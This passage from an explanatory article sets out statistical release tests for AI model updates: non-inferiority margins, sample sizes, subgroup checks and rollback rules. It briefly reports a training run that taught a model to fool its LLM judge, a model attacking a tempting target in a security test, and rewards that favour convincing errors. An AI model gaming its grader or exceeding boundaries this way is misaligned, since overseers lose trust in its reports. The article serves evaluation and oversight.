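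The gap between the models hardly changed, at 8.0 points, then 7.4, then 8.0, because both figures moved together. But comparing Sol's original 12.2% with Astra's revised 2% would have given a gap of 10.2 points. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run. A developer who reruns a test until the result looks good could therefore hide a real rise in errors of a similar size.

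Before testing, the developer should write down:

- the prompts, and each model's settings and time limits
- the versions of the reward model and the fact-checking tool
- who the raters are and what instructions they have
- what counts as an error, a serious error and a refusal
- how many times each test will run
- the results that the candidate needs in order to pass.

The people training the candidate should not see the prompts. If the developer later finds a mistake in the test, it should fix it, rerun both models and publish the old and new results. OpenAI legitimately revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the original test. The developer must also publish the number of prompts. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the Astra card omits this number for OpenAI's internal hallucination test, so readers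 can't work out the margin of error.

### Splitting the gain in reward

Keeping the prompts and raters fixed rules out changes in either as the reason for a higher reward. The developer still has to control for refusals by comparing the models on questions that both answered, for length by asking for answers of equal length, and for style by swapping the formatting.

OpenAI applies a simple version of the length correction to HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. It subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Astra scored 4.1 points higher than Sol before the correction and 4.2 points higher after it, so longer answers do not explain the gain. This comparison doesn't show how many claims were false, which needs a separate count.

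### How many extra errors are acceptable?

No test can prove that two models have exactly the same error rate. The developer therefore has to choose the largest increase it would accept, called the *non-inferiority margin*, before seeing the results. The candidate passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for

candidate's error rate − current model's error rate

lies below the margin.

Suppose the current model gets 10% of answers wrong and the margin is 2 percentage points. If the interval for the change in error rate runs from −1.4 to +1.4 points, the candidate passes. If it runs from −0.5 to +2.3, the candidate fails, because an increase of more than 2 points is still plausible. Under this rule, a candidate whose true error rate is exactly 2 points higher has a 2.5% chance of passing.

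The number of prompts needed is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × D / margin²

The 1.96 sets the risk of wrongly passing a candidate at 2.5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing to a candidate exactly as accurate as the current model. D measures how much chance can affect the comparison.

If the models answer different prompts, D is the sum of 0.10 × 0.90 for each model, or 0.18, and the developer needs about 3,530 prompts per model. If both models answer the same prompts, D is the share of prompts on which exactly one of them is wrong. If both are wrong on 6% of prompts and each is wrong alone on another 4%, D is 0.08, and about 1,570 prompts are enough. Using the same prompts cuts the number of answers to check from about 7,060 to about 3,140.

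These figures assume that the models are equally accurate. If the candidate's true error rate is 9%, about 700 shared prompts are enough. If it is 11%, the developer needs about 6,300, because that rate is already halfway to the margin.

The margin should reflect how much harm the extra errors would do. An increase of two points means 20,000 more wrong answers per million, which might be tolerable for film trivia but not for drug doses. Testing against a half-point margin would take 16 times as many prompts, about 25,000.

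Small losses can also add up over successive releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If five updates each raised the error rate by just under 2 percentage points, the rate would go from 10% to nearly 20%, even if each one passed its release check. The developer should also compare each candidate with a fixed older model and limit the total increase.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

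The table shows why a release rule shouldn't treat a change as harmless just because it isn't statistically significant, though developers often do. It uses the same assumptions as before, with both models answering the same prompts and D at 0.08.

| Prompts | Measured change in error rate | 95% interval | Statistically significant? | Passes a 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | +1.0 | −2.2 to +4.2 | No | No |
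| 1,570 | +0.9 | −0.5 to +2.3 | No | No |
| 1,570 | 0.0 | −1.4 to +1.4 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | +1.0 | +0.4 to +1.6 | Yes | Yes |

With 300 prompts, the result is not significant, even though the candidate's error rate could plausibly be 4 points higher. With 10,000, the candidate is clearly worse, but the difference is within the margin. A rule based on significance would release the candidate after the small test and block it after the large one, so it would reward the developer for testing less.

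In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that a decline on hateful requests containing images "is not statistically significant". Readers can't tell from that statement how large a decline the test could have missed, which a confidence interval would show.

It is also easy to read too much into a test that finds no errors. If the true error rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance of seeing no errors in 100 answers. When n answers contain no errors, the highest plausible error rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 answers, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000.

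The 3/n rule also assumes that the checker catches every error. If it catches only 60%, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 clean answers is about 1.7% instead of 1%. The result also applies only to the kind of prompt in the test. In one security test, Astra never attacked a tempting target that Sol had attacked 55.4% of the time. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

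### Testing the groups that matter most

An overall average can hide a serious decline in accuracy on a small group of prompts. If 3% of prompts are about medicines and the error rate on them doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall error rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points. The developer should choose the important groups in advance and give each its own sample and margin. Likely choices are medicine, law, money, long documents, less common languages and questions that raters find hard to check.

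Requiring the candidate to pass in every group makes a bad model less likely to be released, but it also blocks more good ones. Suppose there are ten groups, and a candidate as accurate as the current model has an 80% chance of passing in each. If the results are independent, its chance of passing in all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Doubling the sample to about 3,200 prompts per group raises the chance of passing in each to 98%, and in all ten to 82%. Since that means checking tens of thousands of answers, most developers would do better to pick three or four groups.

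Someone will probably notice that the candidate looks worse in a group the developer hadn't planned to analyze. With enough groups, this will happen by chance, so the developer should test the candidate on new prompts from that group before deciding whether to release it.

### Other checkpoints and training runs

Results from earlier checkpoints help the developer interpret a pass. If errors fell for the first half of training and then rose while the reward kept climbing, the candidate may be worse than an earlier checkpoint even if it is still within the margin.

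If a developer picks the best checkpoint and reports its score from the same test, the checkpoint will look better than it is. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true error rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 1,000 prompts. The lowest measured rate will be about 8.5% on average. The developer should choose a checkpoint using one set of prompts and run the release test on another.

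Testing the candidate shows whether that model is good enough to release, but not whether its training method is reliable. Repeating the training with only the random seed changed would show how much the results vary. This matters most if the developer plans to use the same reward for its next model.

A few repeats can miss a rare problem. In Su's experiments, one training run in 16 produced a model that had learned to fool its LLM judge. If that is the true frequency, three new runs would all avoid the problem about 82% of the time. The developer should therefore test every model it intends to release, even if the same training method has worked before.

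### A limited release with a rollback rule

A candidate that passes can go to a small, random share of users, while the rest keep the current model. User ratings can help find complaints, but the GPT-4o case shows that they cannot be the main evidence. Experts also need to check a random sample of answers from both models.

The developer should decide in advance what would end the trial. For example, experts might check 500 answers from each model every week, and the developer might withdraw the candidate if its measured error rate is more than 3 points higher than the other model's. If the candidate's true error rate is 15% and the other model's is 10%, the developer has about an 83% chance of withdrawing the candidate in the first week. If both rates are 10%, the chance of wrongly withdrawing it is about 6% in any one week and about 21% over four weeks.

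False alarms like these are acceptable because withdrawing a good candidate for a few days usually does less harm than leaving a bad one in place. The developer can then run a larger test to check whether the alarm was real. A single very serious error, such as a dangerous dose stated with confidence, should also pause the trial.

The current model has to stay ready to redeploy throughout the release. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o available, but still needed about a day to roll back fully because it had to keep the service stable.

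### From results to a decision

The table covers candidates that have a higher reward and still answer enough questions. "Flat" means that the interval for the change in errors includes zero and lies below the margin. The rater false positive rate is calculated on questions that both models got wrong.

| Factual errors | Rater false positive rate | Likely meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Not up | The answers have improved | Start a limited release |
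| Down | Up | Fewer errors, but people miss more of those that remain | Release only if raters accept no more wrong answers in total, including in high-risk groups |
| Flat | Not up | The gain is in style, length or some other quality | Release if people benefit from it |
| Flat | Up | Better presentation is hiding errors | Hold, and change the style or the reward |
| Up beyond the margin | Not up | Overoptimization, or more guessing | Hold, and try an earlier checkpoint |
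| Up beyond the margin | Up | The reward favours convincing errors | Reject, and correct the reward |
| Unclear, because the interval crosses the margin | Either | The test was too small | Check more answers |

The hardest case is a candidate with fewer but more convincing errors, like the earlier one that gave 60 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 prompts while raters accepted 15 more wrong ones. Whether to release it depends on what users do with the answers. The lower error rate matters more if a program tests the answers, but the number of errors people accept matters more if they act on the answers directly.

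The developer therefore needs a second margin for the number of wrong answers that raters accept per 1,000 prompts. Without it, a candidate could pass the accuracy requirement while misleading many more people.

### When the candidate fails

The easiest remedy is to go back to an earlier checkpoint. This should work if the model improved before it declined, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But an earlier checkpoint was still trained on the same flawed reward, just for less time. If errors rose from the start, no checkpoint will be better than the original model.

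Correcting the reward takes more work. If the reward model never received the document a question was about, the developer has to supply it. If raters preferred false answers, the developer can correct their labels, as Chaduvula and colleagues did in the DPO experiments described earlier.

They started with about 80,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset. They labelled the answers as true or false, used a language model to write false versions of true answers, and balanced the mixture to get 45,000 pairs. They then swapped the preference labels wherever a false answer had beaten a true one.

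They also changed how strongly the model learned from pairs with one true and one false answer. DPO raises m, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. Its push on a pair normally fades as m grows. For pairs that differed in truth, the researchers replaced m with

m − λ

and set λ to 100. The model then treats these pairs as if it had hardly begun to learn from them, so the push stays strong until m approaches 100.

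Testing each change separately shows what it contributed. The figures are the shares of answers with noticeable factual errors.

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | Swapped labels only | Stronger push only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
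| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

For Qwen2-7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, swapping the labels brought errors back to about their level before training. This suggests that the wrongly ordered pairs caused most of the harm from standard DPO. Larger improvements generally required adding the stronger push. But because the researchers balanced the data by truthfulness, wrongly ordered pairs may have been more common than in ordinary preference data. That would exaggerate both the harm from these pairs and the benefit of swapping their labels.

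Because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the data and graded these results, a test that does not depend on it is especially useful. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which has reference answers, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% with both changes, so some of the improvement was real.

The method did not work equally well for every model. Gemma 2 2B's measured error rate rose from 9.8% before training to 11.6% with both changes. All the published rates are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 test answers per model. If so, and if the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for Gemma 2 2B's change runs from about −2.0 to +5.6 points. Its true error rate may not have risen, but the model would fail a test with a 2-point margin because the interval extends above 2 points.

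Qwen3-8B also became slightly less helpful. True-or-false labels cannot capture answers that are partly right, or accurate but misleading. Errors that the labelling model misses stay in the data as "true" answers, so training may still favour them. A model trained this way has to repeat the whole release test, including the test with human raters.

### Cost, delay and what users want

If an expert takes 10 minutes to check each answer, the 3,140 answers in the main test take about 520 hours, or around $31,000 at $60 an hour. A large developer can easily afford that, but a small one may not be able to. Combining expert labels with an LLM judge's grades can reduce the number of expert labels needed, by about a third if the judge is as good as in the earlier example. A small developer could also accept a 4-point margin, which needs only about 390 prompts, and publish that margin so users know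 how weak the guarantee is.

A short test of every update is safer than a full test of only the updates a developer expects to matter. Developers will be tempted to skip the test for small updates, but OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

Delaying the release of a better candidate also delays its benefits to users. But the developer can do most of the preparation, such as choosing prompts and training raters, before the candidate exists. Twenty fact-checkers could then finish the main test in under a week. If the current model is making dangerous errors, the developer could start the limited release sooner and check more answers during it.

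A more serious objection is that users should decide what a good answer is. If they prefer the candidate, a developer that blocks it may seem to put its own judgement above theirs. This objection is right for tone, humour or fiction, where factual test results should not affect the decision. Chaduvula and colleagues likewise recommend their method for factual and safety-critical tasks, not creative writing.

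For factual questions, people's preferences depend on what they know. In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers clearly preferred the better adviser only after they found out what they had bought. Someone who likes an answer because they think it is true wants the truth, and checking the facts before release protects that preference.

Users differ in how they weigh errors against refusals. A novelist might want a guess where a nurse would want "I don't know". A developer can let users choose how cautious the model should be and test each setting against its own margin.
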